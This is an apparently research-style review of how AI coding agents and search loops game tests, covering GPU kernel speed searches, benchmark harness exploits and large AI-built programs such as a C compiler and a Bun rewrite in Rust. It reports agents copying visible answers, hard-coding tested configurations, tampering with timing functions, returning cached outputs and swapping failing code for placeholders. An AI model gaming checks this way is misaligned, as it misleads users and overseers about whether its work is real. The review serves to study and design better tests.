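The 13 models come from only four families, which weakens the correlation as evidence. The GPT models exploited the answers in 61% of runs and the Claude models in 27%, while three Llama models and DeepSeek R1, all older, rarely or never did. Much of the correlation could therefore reflect how companies trained particular families rather than capability.

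Other studies have found similar results. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which gives models tools and multi-step tasks, found no exploits by Claude Opus 4.5 and a few by GPT-4o. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 88.5% of the tasks, and GPT-4o solved 79.5%.

| Study | What it counted | Pattern across models |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Public pass rate minus hidden pass rate | Smaller gaps in stronger models |
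| Chen and colleagues | Runs that used visible answers as a shortcut | More in stronger models |
| Zhong and colleagues | Passes on impossible tasks | Generally more in stronger models, but fewer in Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 than in the older Sonnet 3.7 |
| Gabor and colleagues | Gaming found in the code or test files | No significant trend over time, but a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models |
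| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | Exploits during tasks with tools | From 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero |

Greater ability probably makes gaming the tests both easier and less necessary. Whether a model games them then depends heavily on its training and the task, so a buyer can't infer much from a general capability score. Gabor and colleagues add that a decline in gaming on a fixed benchmark may only mean that models now solve those problems honestly and would still game harder ones.

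### User pressure and explicit prohibitions

Chen and colleagues also varied the simulated user's tone, running each of four models once on each of three tasks, for only 12 runs per tone. By the fifth round, 25% of runs with a polite user had exploited the public answers, compared with 75% with a demanding user who used several exclamation marks, and the average round of the first exploit fell from 19.7 to 4.1. With an abusive user, 42% of runs had exploited the answers by the fifth round, fewer than with the demanding user, but results from 12 runs are noisy.

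They then tested two additions to the instructions, keeping the demanding user. Under the original wording, all 12 runs exploited the answers. When the prompt described the public answers as part of a held-out test, not meant for training or tuning, nine still did. After rereading this wording, one model ruled out training on the answers but copied them into its predictions. A short prohibition on using the answers for training, tuning, calibration or direct prediction reduced the number to one (8.3%). A clear prohibition therefore seems enough to stop most of these agents from exploiting the answers.

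A larger experiment was much less encouraging. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, planted shortcuts in three kinds of artificial data and ran seven agents 90 times each under each set of instructions. In one task, the same users or devices appeared in the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up a user's typical value instead of learning a general rule. The hidden test contained only new users. When the instructions included a rule warning against such shortcuts, the share of runs that judges classed as cheating fell from 60.2% to 54.0%.

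Different models can't explain the disagreement, because both experiments included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rule in the larger experiment lowered their rates by about 24, 6 and 9 points respectively. The kind of shortcut probably matters more. Chen and colleagues banned a specific act that an agent can easily recognise in its own code, whereas averaging a user's past values is often a good method and becomes a mistake only if future users will be new. Failing to notice the problem is only part of the explanation, though, because six of the seven agents usually showed that they had noticed it in the runs that both judges classed as cheating.

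Zhong and colleagues similarly found that stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% on contest problems with contradictory tests, but a comparable change cut it only from 66% to 54% on SWE-bench, where the code is larger and the conflict harder to spot. Letting the agent end the task by asking for human help worked better on SWE-bench. It cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but reduced Claude Opus 4.1's much less.

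## Automated search for speed under a correctness test

The coding agents in the last section were trying to pass more tests. Developers also use search loops to make a working program faster. The loop keeps a new version only if it passes the tests and runs faster than the current one. Code that handles an input no test covers doesn't help a version pass and may slow it down, so the loop favours programs that leave it out.

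Most of the evidence comes from kernels, small programs that a graphics processing unit (GPU) runs in thousands of copies at once on different data. A configuration is the set of sizes and parameters that a kernel runs on, such as the dimensions of a grid. Users may need many configurations, but a test harness can time only a few.

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example from KernelBench, a set of 250 kernel-writing tasks. One task was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The tests used random numbers between 0 and 1. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked whether the input had the tested shape and, if so, returned it unchanged. The kernel passed with a measured speedup of 374 times, though a single test with negative numbers would have exposed it.

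### Twenty-two tasks with one held-out configuration each

Most kernels that neglect untested inputs are harder to spot. In August 2026 Gallego published an experiment with ten scientific tasks, such as simulating gravity, and twelve cryptographic ones. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each worked on the tasks separately, using an Apple M1 Pro chip. All runs used the same loop:

1. The model reads the specification, the current kernel and the latest results, then writes a new kernel.
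2. The harness runs the new kernel in three configurations.
3. If any output is wrong, the score is zero. Otherwise, the harness expresses each speed as a share of the hardware's limit and takes the geometric mean.
4. The new kernel replaces the current one only if its score is higher.

After 10 to 15 rounds on most tasks, the harness ran the final kernel in a fourth configuration not used in the search. Nobody asked the models to game the tests, and the specifications required kernels to work for general parameter values.

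Of 65 completed runs, 53 produced a kernel at least 5% faster than the starting version in the three tested configurations. On held-out cases, 16 of those 53 kernels (30%) produced wrong output or had a speedup below 5%. Gallego had a language model examine the code and results to find out why, and reviewed its findings.

| Explanation | Apparent wins | Counted as carrying over |
|---|---|---|
| Code tuned for the tested configurations and correct but slow in the held-out one | 9 | No |
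| Wrong answers from code that the search never exercised | 2 | No |
| A method that suited the tested data or sizes | 3 | No |
| A real improvement that the hardware's limits hid in the held-out configuration | 2 | No |
| A special branch for a held-out configuration that the task text had revealed | 4 | Yes |
| Other wins | 33 | Yes |

The 30% figure therefore includes two harmless cases and leaves out four suspicious ones. Adjusting for both gives 18 of 53, or 34%.

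Most of the 16 failures did little damage. Twelve kernels ran at 0.88 to 1.02 times the starting speed in the held-out configuration, so users would have lost the promised gain but little else. Two were three to four times slower than the starting version, and two gave wrong answers. Passing the correctness tests was therefore a better guide to performance in the held-out configuration than the measured speedup.

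The other 37 wins (70%) carried over, some to very different configurations. For a task that adds points on an elliptic curve, Claude wrote a kernel that read the curve's constants at run time instead of hard-coding them. It was 2.70 times as fast as the original on the tested curve and 2.71 times as fast on another.

### Fast code for the tested case

One cryptographic task, sumcheck, combines d tables of numbers, and d was 2 in all three tested configurations. In the fourth round, Claude added the branch `if (d == 2u)`, with three multiplications written out, and left a general loop for other values. It described d = 2 as "the benchmark case". The kernel ran 8.14 times as fast as the original in the search but only 0.90 times as fast in the held-out configuration, where d was 3.

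The branch may not explain the whole slowdown, because the held-out configuration also did its arithmetic with a different prime number. When Gallego repeated the search, Claude produced a kernel without the branch. This kernel was 5.3 times as fast in the search but 0.89 times as fast in the held-out configuration. The slowdown came from the arithmetic for the second prime, which Claude had not tuned.

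The branch counts as test gaming. But programmers often write fast code for common cases, and Zhang and colleagues deliberately left the tested shapes unchanged in their hidden tests because they consider specialising for those shapes legitimate. If the two measured speeds are typical, the sumcheck kernel saves a user time overall as long as cases with d = 2 took up at least 11% of the original kernel's running time in that user's workload.

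GPT-5.5's kernel for the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into frequencies, is much harder to justify. It had fast routines for lengths 32, 64 and 128 but used a crude method for every other length. At the held-out length of 256, that method needed about 32 times as much arithmetic per output as the original kernel. The new kernel was 2.95 times as fast as the original in the search, but only 0.23 times as fast in the held-out configuration. By the same calculation, users would need to spend about 84% of their original running time on the tested lengths to save time overall.

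A kernel's speed can also depend on the tested configuration even if no branch in the code checks for it. Claude sped up a multiplication routine by storing a small table in each thread's private memory. The tested mode, which used three copies of the routine per thread, ran 2.10 times as fast. The held-out mode used 15 copies, which overloaded the chip's fastest storage and caused a threefold slowdown.

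### Wrong answers in code that never ran

Another cryptographic kernel had to support two primes, but the search used only one. For the other, Gemini replaced slow division with multiplication by a precomputed constant, a standard technique, but the constant was off by 5 in about 9 billion. The search never ran that code, so the kernel kept its 36.5-fold speedup and perfect pass rate. It produced the wrong output in the held-out configuration, which used the second prime. GPT-5.5 used the correct constant, and its kernel was 46 times as fast as the original in the search and 27 times as fast in the held-out configuration.

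Gemini's mistake looks like an ordinary bug that the tests missed. *Metal-Sci* (Gallego, 2026), which introduced the scientific tasks, describes a mistake that came directly from specialising for the tested values. Claude wrote a program for drawing random samples in d dimensions, with separate versions for the tested values 8, 16 and 32. Any other value went to the version for 32. When d was 24, the program processed 32 entries instead of 24, and the relationships between the sampled variables were far from correct. In the search, the program ran 10.6 times as fast as the original. A user might not notice the fault, because the program still returned plausible-looking random numbers.

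### Held-out configurations that the task text revealed

The specifications for three of the cryptographic tasks accidentally named the held-out configuration. One task measured a hash function, SHA3-256, and its specification listed a related function, SHAKE128, for the held-out test. Gemini wrote a branch that checked for SHAKE128's exact parameters. The kernel was 10.4 times as fast as the original in the search and 15.7 times as fast in the held-out configuration, so it counted as a success.

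Gallego then ran all three models on these tasks again, once with the revealing text and once without it. Four of the nine kernels written with the text contained a branch for the held-out configuration, and all four branches disappeared when the text was removed. One other kernel had a branch for the held-out hash length, but that is a standard length a model can guess, and the kernel was fast at the other lengths too.

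With the text removed, eight of the nine kernels passed the held-out test, up from seven. Gallego emphasises one task on which GPT-5.5's held-out result fell from 2.31 times the original speed to 0.68 times, and concludes that the leaked text had hidden a failure to generalise. That is possible, but on the same task Claude went from wrong answers to 2.29 times the original speed, and Gemini went from 0.54 times to 2.17 times. Removing the text is unlikely to have helped them. With one run per condition, chance could account for all three changes. The disappearance of the four branches is better evidence that models use such leaks.

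### A method that needed evenly spread data

One task sorts points into numbered buckets and adds up the contents of each. During the search, the points were spread evenly across the buckets. Gemini assigned one worker to each bucket, so the workers shared the load and the kernel ran 6.87 times as fast as the original. In the held-out data, one bucket received about 38% of the points. Its worker had to process them one after another while the others had little to do, and the speedup fell to 1.02 times.

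Claude used a different design that also relied on evenly spread data, and its speedup fell from 8.36 times to 1.18 times. That was still above the 5% threshold, so this kernel counts among the wins that carried over. Both models had chosen a sensible method for the data they were given, and only differently distributed data could reveal the problem. Neither kernel contained code to detect the tests.

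### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

Some kernels exploit the harness itself. On 20 February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels for Nvidia's GPUs. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, reported that the system matched or beat PyTorch, a widely used library for AI programming, on 186 of KernelBench's 250 tasks. The median speedup on those tasks was 1.52, and some operations ran at least 50 times as fast.

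Outsiders could not confirm the speedups. Clark (2025) reports in *Import AI 401* that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that they avoided the correctness check. By 24 February Sakana had issued a correction acknowledging that its system "had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code" and had used it in a number of cases (quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025).

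Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the benchmark's developers, describes an exploit of this type in which the harness reads the new kernel's output from the same memory that the reference program used. A kernel that does nothing can then pass, because the reference program's correct answer is still there. Adding more tests would not help, because the reference program would leave the correct answer behind every time.

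The lab recommends comparing each result with the hardware's maximum speed. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations, and an Nvidia H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion per second at the relevant precision. No kernel that does the full calculation can finish in less than 0.138 milliseconds, so a faster time means something is wrong. This check catches impossible speeds but misses modest gains from skipping part of the work.

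Sakana later published a more careful evaluation, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), in which a revised system achieved an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks. The average fell to 1.49 times after the researchers excluded tasks with exploitable flaws, some of which had produced false speedups of 50 to 120 times. The system had evidently made some real improvements, but KernelBench tested each task in only one configuration, so even the lower figure is weak evidence of speedups in general use.

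Newer agents exploit harnesses too. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) rejected 589 submissions (14.5% of the total) for exploits. Of these, 259 calculated with less precision than the task required, another 134 tampered with functions such as the one that measures elapsed time, and 67 saved the correct outputs during the correctness check and returned them during the timed run.

### Kernels that work alone and fail together

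A kernel can legitimately pass a test on its own and still fail inside a larger program. *FASTKERNELS* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with kernels from real AI models. Its benchmark has basic operations, combinations of them, and whole layers built from both. Five agents tried to beat the kernels used in production software.

The researchers first tested each new layer using production kernels as its parts. Across the five agents, 71 layers were correct and at least as fast as the production version. When the researchers replaced the parts with the same agent's own winning kernels, 26 of the 71 layers (37%) failed the correctness check. For OpenAI's Codex, 13 of 18 failed. Every part had passed its own tests, so the failures came from combining them, as in the database programs that Zhao and colleagues tested.

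Much of this was avoidable. When the agents rewrote the combined operations and layers using their own finished parts, they produced 80 correct and faster layers, compared with 45 after the swap. The agents had more time and a second attempt, but they could also test their code with the parts it would use.

Oliaro and colleagues next put the agents' winning kernels into 11 complete AI models. Only 22 of 110 attempts (20%) ran correctly without changes. One bad kernel can break a whole model, so this doesn't mean that 80% of the kernels were faulty. Most of the failures with a known cause were crashes or conflicts with the compiler, which a developer would notice. But some sets of kernels made an image generator produce only texture, even though they had passed every separate check.

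After the researchers removed the kernels that caused failures, the best agent's average speedup in complete models was 1.25. Four of the five agents had averaged between 1.6 and 6.6 when their kernels were tested separately. The separate tests were also a poor guide to which agent's kernels would work in complete models. At every level of those tests, Claude Code did at least as well as KDA, which runs the same Claude model inside a planning and review system. But only 6 of the 11 complete models worked with Claude Code's remaining kernels, while all 11 worked with KDA's.

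### Designing a better speed test

Testing a held-out configuration takes only one extra run at the end of a search. That run should measure speed as well as correctness, because a correctness check alone would have caught only two of Gallego's 16 failures. The configuration should also be hard to guess. Grid widths of 192 and 1,536 exposed kernels with special code for powers of two. A prime from a short list of cryptographic standards is a poor choice, because a model can write a branch for every prime on the list. The data should vary too, because even a secret, unusual size will not expose a method that relies on evenly spread data.

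Searching the code for conditions on configuration values is a useful first check, but it would have missed the overloaded multiplication routine and Gemini's wrong constant. Gallego also argues that written rules don't help. The sumcheck specification banned fixing parameter values when the kernel was compiled, and Claude obeyed by reading d at run time and branching on it. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), by contrast, treats written rules as necessary. Its agents reported speedups above 1,000 times by returning stored outputs, and it added explicit rules against such exploits to every agent's instructions. As in the earlier experiments with explicit prohibitions, rules probably work better against a specific act, such as returning stored outputs, than against specialisation in general.

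The 30% failure rate is not a reliable estimate for other searches. One researcher, Gallego, designed the experiment and ran it on one chip, usually with a single run for each model and task. Even if the 53 wins were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 20% to 44%. A second language model graded 21 of the kernels without seeing the first verdicts and agreed on the explanation for 15 of them. Gallego also chose many of the held-out configurations to expose particular shortcuts, so they are not a sample of what users run. Each task had only one held-out configuration, so a kernel that passed could still be slow or wrong in another.

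## Large programs built by AI against public test suites

A GPU kernel is usually short enough for a person to read. Developers have also used AI agents and public test suites to write programs of up to several hundred thousand lines, which hardly anyone will read in full. Claude's C Compiler, which translates C programs into machine code, is the most useful of these to study because several people outside the project have checked it.

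### How 16 agents built a C compiler

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in early 2026. Carlini works at Anthropic and helped design the impossible tasks in ImpossibleBench. The agents had no internet access. Each one picked a task, wrote a file claiming it, merged its changes into the shared code and started on the next task. In two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote about 100,000 lines of Rust code for just under $20,000.

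Carlini left the coding to the agents and worked mostly on the tests, because an agent with a faulty test will solve the wrong problem. The tests came from existing compiler suites and from scripts that built open-source programs, and Carlini added more after seeing what the agents got wrong. One suite was the GCC torture suite, more than 900 C programs named after the widely used open-source compiler GCC. While many tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. Once the pass rate reached 99%, each agent tried to get a different real program to compile, such as the database SQLite.

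This division of labour broke down on the Linux kernel. Compiling it was a single pass-or-fail test, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini then used GCC as a trusted reference. A new test harness compiled a randomly chosen majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the agents' compiler had handled its share correctly. If it failed, the harness could recompile some of that share with GCC to narrow down the fault. This let each agent work on a different bug.

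The finished compiler built a working Linux kernel for three types of processor. It also compiled the database PostgreSQL and the game Doom, and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler suites, including the torture suite. Carlini listed several limits:

- It relied on GCC for the 16-bit code that starts Linux on x86 processors, because its own version of that code was almost twice the permitted size.
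- Its assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a runnable file, still had bugs, so the demonstration used GCC's.
- It could not build every project.
- Its fastest code ran more slowly than GCC's code with all optimisations turned off.
- New features and fixes often broke things that had worked before.

An earlier attempt with Claude Opus 4.5 produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. High pass rates on these suites were therefore poor evidence that a compiler could handle real software. Compiling the kernel was a much harder test.

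### What random programs found

A miscompilation occurs when a compiler silently produces a program that behaves in a way the C standard doesn't allow. Csmith and YARPGen generate random C programs to expose such faults. A GitHub report cited by Regehr (2026) found that Claude's C Compiler miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. A 14% failure rate on Csmith programs is compatible with a 99% pass rate on the torture suite, because a random program can contain a great many calculations and fails if any one result is wrong.

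Regehr, whose research group created both generators, wanted to know how far the compiler was from being correct. He ran YARPGen until a program failed, used another tool to shrink it to a few lines, and asked OpenAI's Codex to fix the fault. One of the shrunken programs includes these lines:

```c
unsigned a = 3357492005;
int b;
/* inside main: */
b = a / (long)3;
```

The rest of the program prints `b`. The answer should be 1,119,164,001, because C drops the fraction, but the compiled program got it wrong.

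One of the bugs on Regehr's list probably explains this. Division is slow, so compilers replace division by a fixed number with a multiplication. Claude's C Compiler did this with a method that was valid only for numbers that fit in a signed 32-bit variable, which can hold at most 2,147,483,647, but it also used the method for larger unsigned numbers such as `a`. The usual way to divide by 3 with this method is to multiply by 1,431,655,766, divide by 2³² and drop the fraction. The result before the fraction is dropped is slightly too high. For positive numbers within the limit, the error is less than a third and never changes the final answer, so a test that divided one of them would have passed. For `a`, the error is about 0.52, which turns 1,119,164,001.67 into 1,119,164,002.19, so the answer would come out one too high.

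Ten of the 11 bugs that Regehr and Codex fixed involved the size or sign of whole numbers. Regehr thought most of them were mistakes someone might make when writing a compiler without reading the C standard closely. After the fixes, about 200,000 more YARPGen programs and about 200,000 Csmith programs exposed no miscompilations. The YARPGen result alone would be weak evidence because YARPGen had guided the fixes. Regehr had not used Csmith to find the bugs, so it served as a hidden suite for the repaired compiler. If the programs are independent, the Csmith result means, with 95% confidence, that the compiler miscompiles fewer than about one Csmith program in 66,000.

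Regehr had thought the compiler might be too specialised for its original tests to be repaired. Eleven small fixes showed that it could be, at least for the part of C that the two generators use. He expects more bugs in its handling of the rest of C and doesn't consider the compiler even a useful prototype by professional standards.

### Programs the compiler should have rejected

Zhao and colleagues ran the compiler on SpecBench's C task. It passed 97.8% of the public tests (45 of 46) and 83.3% of the hidden ones (249 of 299). The gap was 14.5 percentage points, compared with a median of 55 for agents that used the AIDE search loop to write a C compiler for the benchmark.

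Nearly all the failures came from the 61 hidden tests that contain invalid programs. The compiler accepted a call that passed three values to a function with two parameters, and a statement that assigned the text "hello" to a numeric variable. It passed over 97% of the tests with valid programs, so it must have failed at least 43 of the 61 tests with invalid ones.

The hidden pass rate overstates how well the compiler handles unseen tests, because 150 of the 299 hidden tests came from the torture suite that the agents had used during development, although Zhao and colleagues call their check independent. If the compiler passed all 150, it passed only 99 of the other 149 (66%), and the gap roughly doubles to 31 points. The hidden pass rate also depends on the share of invalid programs in the suite, which Zhao and colleagues set at a fifth. Someone who compiles a finished program such as SQLite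 may never notice that the compiler accepts invalid code, but a programmer writing new code depends on the compiler to catch mistakes.

Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler*, a review by an experienced compiler writer, had already found the same weakness in February. The compiler handled many rarely used features of C but wrongly accepted arithmetic on whole records and repeated declarations of the same name. Zhao and colleagues blame the torture suite, which they say never checks that a compiler rejects invalid code. The reviewer blames the model's training data, since most published code compiles. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested either. The Ada validation suite, which includes deliberately invalid programs, would have exposed this kind of fault.

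The reviewer also found code for an optimisation that is meant to calculate a repeated expression only once. In a few trials, the optimisation had no effect on the machine code. A suite that checks only a program's output can't detect this, because the program gives the same answers with or without the optimisation.

Zhao and colleagues describe the project differently from Carlini. They report 186,000 lines, continuous human supervision, agents working entirely against the torture suite, and a 100% pass rate on that suite. Carlini reports 100,000 lines, no active human intervention, several suites and a 99% pass rate. Shape of Code's count of 106,000 lines supports Carlini on size, although Zhao and colleagues may have counted a later version. The disagreement about supervision matters more, because Zhao and colleagues cite the compiler as evidence that a gap remains even under careful human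 guidance. Carlini guided the agents mainly by improving the tests, so the project provides little evidence of what close supervision of the code would achieve.

### Three projects with an existing program to follow

The compiler's agents started from nothing. In three other projects, agents could follow a program that already worked.

| Project | What the agents wrote | Program they followed | Result on the public suite |
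|---|---|---|---|
| JustHTML | A parser for web pages, about 3,000 lines of Python | html5ever, a parser written in Rust | 100% of the page-structure tests in html5lib-tests, except those that need scripts |
| Ladybird | Part of a browser's JavaScript engine, about 25,000 lines of Rust | The browser's own C++ code | No new failures in 52,898 Test262 tests |
| Bun | A program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, about 780,000 lines of Rust | Bun's own code in the language Zig | 100% of its own suite, about 60,000 tests |

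Friendly Bit's *How I wrote JustHTML using coding agents* describes how the developer Emil Stenström twice used a coding agent to raise a parser's pass rate from under 1% to 100%. The first parser was three times slower than an existing one, and he discarded it. For the second, he told the agent to consult html5ever. He then had the agent delete code that no test ran, reasoning that the tests covered everything important. This cut one part of the parser from 786 lines to 453.

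That reasoning treats the suite as the complete specification. Stenström soon worried that the agent had deleted too much and asked it to write a fuzzer, a program that generates large numbers of strange inputs. The fuzzer broke the parser, which still passed every test in the suite. The agent fixed each fault and added a test for it, after which the parser handled 3 million generated pages without crashing. But this fuzzer detects only crashes and hangs, so it would miss a page that was parsed incorrectly. Stenström's project now requires the tests to run every line and branch, but a developer can meet this requirement by deleting untested code instead of writing new tests.

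According to JustHTML's developer documentation, html5lib-tests checks the structure a parser builds from a page, not a standard set of error messages. JustHTML reports only a small set of errors, and its strict mode can't fully check whether a page is valid. This limitation resembles the C compiler's weakness, except that it is deliberate and documented for users.

Willison (2026), in *12 posts tagged “conformance-suites”*, mentions porting the JustHTML parser to JavaScript in a few hours with Codex and GPT-5.2. A port like this tends to inherit any mistakes in the original that the tests miss, so a high pass rate for the port is not independent evidence that the original is correct.

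Ladybird's developers had a much stronger check. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) describes a two-week port from C++ to Rust of the parts that read JavaScript and turn it into bytecode, the simple instructions that the engine then runs. Kling, who founded the project, directed AI agents with hundreds of small prompts and had other models review the code. The Rust version had to produce exactly the same bytecode as the C++ version. Comparing bytecode can expose a difference even when both versions would pass a test. Any web page can also serve as a test, because the C++ version supplies the expected output. Kling browsed the web with both versions running side by side and compared their output for every script, a method called differential testing.

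This is good evidence that the two versions are equivalent, but not that either is correct, because the new version should reproduce every mistake in the old one. "No regressions" on Test262 means only that the port still passes every test the old version passed. Ladybird (2026) reported that the Rust version was on by default on all platforms within days of Kling's account. Both reports appeared in February, too soon to show faults that would emerge with longer use.

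### The Bun rewrite and its later defects

Bun is the best-documented case of defects found after the tests had passed. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how up to 64 copies of Claude translated the code into Rust file by file. Bun's test suite was written in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript, so the same tests could run on the old and new versions. The new version passed the whole suite on every platform after 11 days. Sumner, who created Bun and now works for Anthropic, reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test.

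When Sumner asked the agents to make the code compile, they took shortcuts, replacing functions that had errors with empty placeholders. He then told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. Two or more reviewers examined each change without seeing the reasoning of the agent that wrote it, and they caught bugs that the compiler had accepted, including one that would have freed the same memory twice. Sumner also read a lot of the code, comparing the old and new versions.

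By July, the developers knew of 19 regressions, things that had worked in the old version but failed in the new one, and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In Zig, the code inside an `assert` check runs in every build. The agents replaced `assert` with Rust's `debug_assert!`, which release builds omit. One such check also added a file to the list that Bun uses to update a web page while a programmer edits it. In the release build, the file was never added, and some pages stopped updating properly. Another regression came from a placeholder value that cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that some real projects exceeded.

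After merging the new code, the team ran 11 rounds of AI security review and began fuzzing Bun's parsers continuously. By July the fuzzer had run them 100 billion times and led to about 15 fixes. Anthropic had been shipping the Rust version inside Claude Code since 17 June. Prisma, a company that runs customers' programs on Bun, chose the Rust version after testing it on memory leaks and a connection failure that had affected the old one.

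The first stable version in Rust, *Bun 1.4* (2026), came out on 20 August. The release notes for *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), published on 4 September, list 202 fixed issues, at least 15 of them labelled as regressions in 1.4.0. For instance, web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less timed out too early. Some of these regressions may come from the many features added in 1.4 rather than from the translation to Rust, because the notes don't separate the two.

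Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, thinks the tests could not justify replacing so much code. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), he asks why a suite that had missed so many bugs in the Zig version should be good enough for a million lines of unreviewed code. The 19 regressions show that the suite was not enough. But "unreviewed" is too strong, since AI reviewers examined every line and Sumner read part of the code. The new version could also be an improvement without being free of bugs. Many of the old bugs were memory errors, which Rust's compiler largely prevents without any tests, except in the roughly 4% of the code marked "unsafe". In one trial of 2,000 builds, memory use fell from 6.7 gigabytes to 0.6.

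### General programs with missing parts

These projects suggest that a good public suite can guide agents to a program that works well beyond the tests, but also that agents leave out whatever the suite doesn't check. Claude's C Compiler is evidence for both. It handled nearly all the new combinations of valid features in SpecBench, and after 11 small fixes it withstood hundreds of thousands of random programs. But it had hardly any of the checks that every C compiler needs to reject invalid code.

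Factors other than the test suites helped these programs handle untested inputs. In three of the four projects, the agents followed an existing program that already handled many such inputs. Carlini's agents had no existing program to consult, but Regehr points out that models have seen many C compilers in training. Carlini's project also had far more varied targets than SpecBench's 46 public tests. One was the Linux kernel, which no table of stored answers could compile. The compiler cost almost $20,000, while SpecBench's Claude Code runs cost about $3 each on average. Any of these differences could explain why Carlini's agents produced a real compiler while one SpecBench agent produced a lookup table.

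Some of the missing parts would have been easy to predict. Shape of Code notes that the C standard has 80 clauses defining what a compiler must reject, and that a free collection of tests for them exists. If Carlini had added those tests, the agents would probably have built many of the missing checks. A developer can look for such gaps by marking every requirement in the specification that has no test. This would not have revealed Bun's lower limit on file names, which was a side effect of the translation and would not appear in any list of requirements.

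### What success stories cannot show

Developers are more likely to write about a project that worked than one they abandoned, so these cases are no guide to how often the method succeeds. Carlini mentions the failed Opus 4.5 compiler only in passing, in an account of the one that worked. The projects are also unusually well suited to the method. Stenström recommends choosing a task that already has many tests, and few programs have a suite as thorough as html5lib-tests or Test262. Carlini and Sumner both work for the company that sells the model they used, although both are fairly open about what went wrong.

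None of the projects had a comparison group of agents working without the tests. The published accounts therefore can't show whether Bun's translation would have been much worse without its tests, or whether working to pass them caused any of the 19 regressions.

The number of known defects also depends on how hard people have looked. Regehr tested Claude's C Compiler because it was famous and he had the right tools, and most programs built by agents won't get that attention. In January 2026 Cursor, which makes a programming tool, announced that its agents had written a web browser of over a million lines in about a week. According to Willison, sceptics soon noticed that the browser's automated checks were failing and that it lacked build instructions. After the developers added them, Willison got the browser running and found a huge plus sign beside Google's search button. Anyone who opens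 the page can see that fault, but Regehr needed a random program generator to find a division that was probably off by one.

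## Audits of the test suites themselves

Regehr's random programs exposed faults in a compiler that had passed nearly all its tests. A fault in an accepted program also reveals a weakness in the suite that accepted it. An audit looks for such weaknesses by taking programs that nobody is changing any more and checking whether the suite was right to accept or reject each one. Every measurement of a public–hidden gap relies on the hidden tests being correct. Ahmed and colleagues, for instance, left open how many of their rejected patches had failed because of bad tests.

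A suite can accept a wrong program, usually because no test reaches the fault. It can also reject a correct program because a test requires something the specification doesn't. The table shows how these errors change the share of tasks a model appears to solve when the tests accept 20% of wrong programs, reject 20% of correct ones, or do both.

| Tasks really solved | Score if tests accept some wrong programs | Score if tests reject some correct programs | Score with both errors |
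|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | 16% | 32% |
| 50% | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| 90% | 92% | 72% | 74% |

Lenient tests raise the scores of weak models most, because weak models submit more wrong programs. Strict tests lower the scores of strong models most, and here no model can score above 80% unless lenient tests pass some of its wrong programs. Together, the two errors shrink the gap between the best and worst models from 70 points to 42, but the order of the models stays the same. Adding tests can correct only the leniency, and an added test that requires too much makes the strictness worse.

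### Tests that accept wrong programs

The best-known early audit, EvalPlus (2023), added many more test inputs for each problem in HumanEval, the set of short Python exercises that Stroebl and colleagues later used. Some programs that had passed the original tests failed the new ones, so the models' scores fell.

Professionally written suites have gaps too. AtCoder, a Japanese programming contest site, grades submissions with hidden official tests. In August 2026 Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, audited 20,375 accepted C++ programs for 106 AtCoder problems, taking up to 200 programs per problem. The audit had five main steps:

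1. A coding agent read the problem statement and one accepted solution, then wrote up to 50 test inputs. It saw neither the official tests nor the programs under audit.
2. The researchers took the expected outputs from eight accepted solutions, including the one the agent had seen.
3. They flagged any audited program that crashed or gave a different output, if the official tests had missed the fault.
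4. A checker written from the problem statement alone rejected inputs that broke the problem's rules.
5. The researchers compared the expected outputs with those of up to 80 other accepted programs and withdrew a flag if the majority sided with the flagged program.

OpenAI's Codex flagged 729 programs whose failures the researchers could reproduce. The larger vote removed 125 of them, including 123 for one problem on which the eight reference solutions were in the minority. Another 15 dropped out because their outputs differed only by rounding. That left 589 faulty programs, or 2.9% of those audited, across 74 of the 106 problems.

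Five agents working separately found 906 faulty programs between them (about 4.4%). Codex found only 65% of these, so one auditor's failure to find more faults is weak evidence that none remain. The researchers also discarded 1,094 programs reported by the other four agents, because every input that exposed them was illegal. For example, an input might contain a loop when the problem promised a graph without any. Without this check, the audit would have reported more than twice as many faulty programs.

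These figures are fairly trustworthy for the sample, since people reviewed 203 of the 906 findings and overturned none. But the sample covers only 8.9% of the accepted C++ submissions to these problems and was not random, so neither percentage is an error rate for the whole site.

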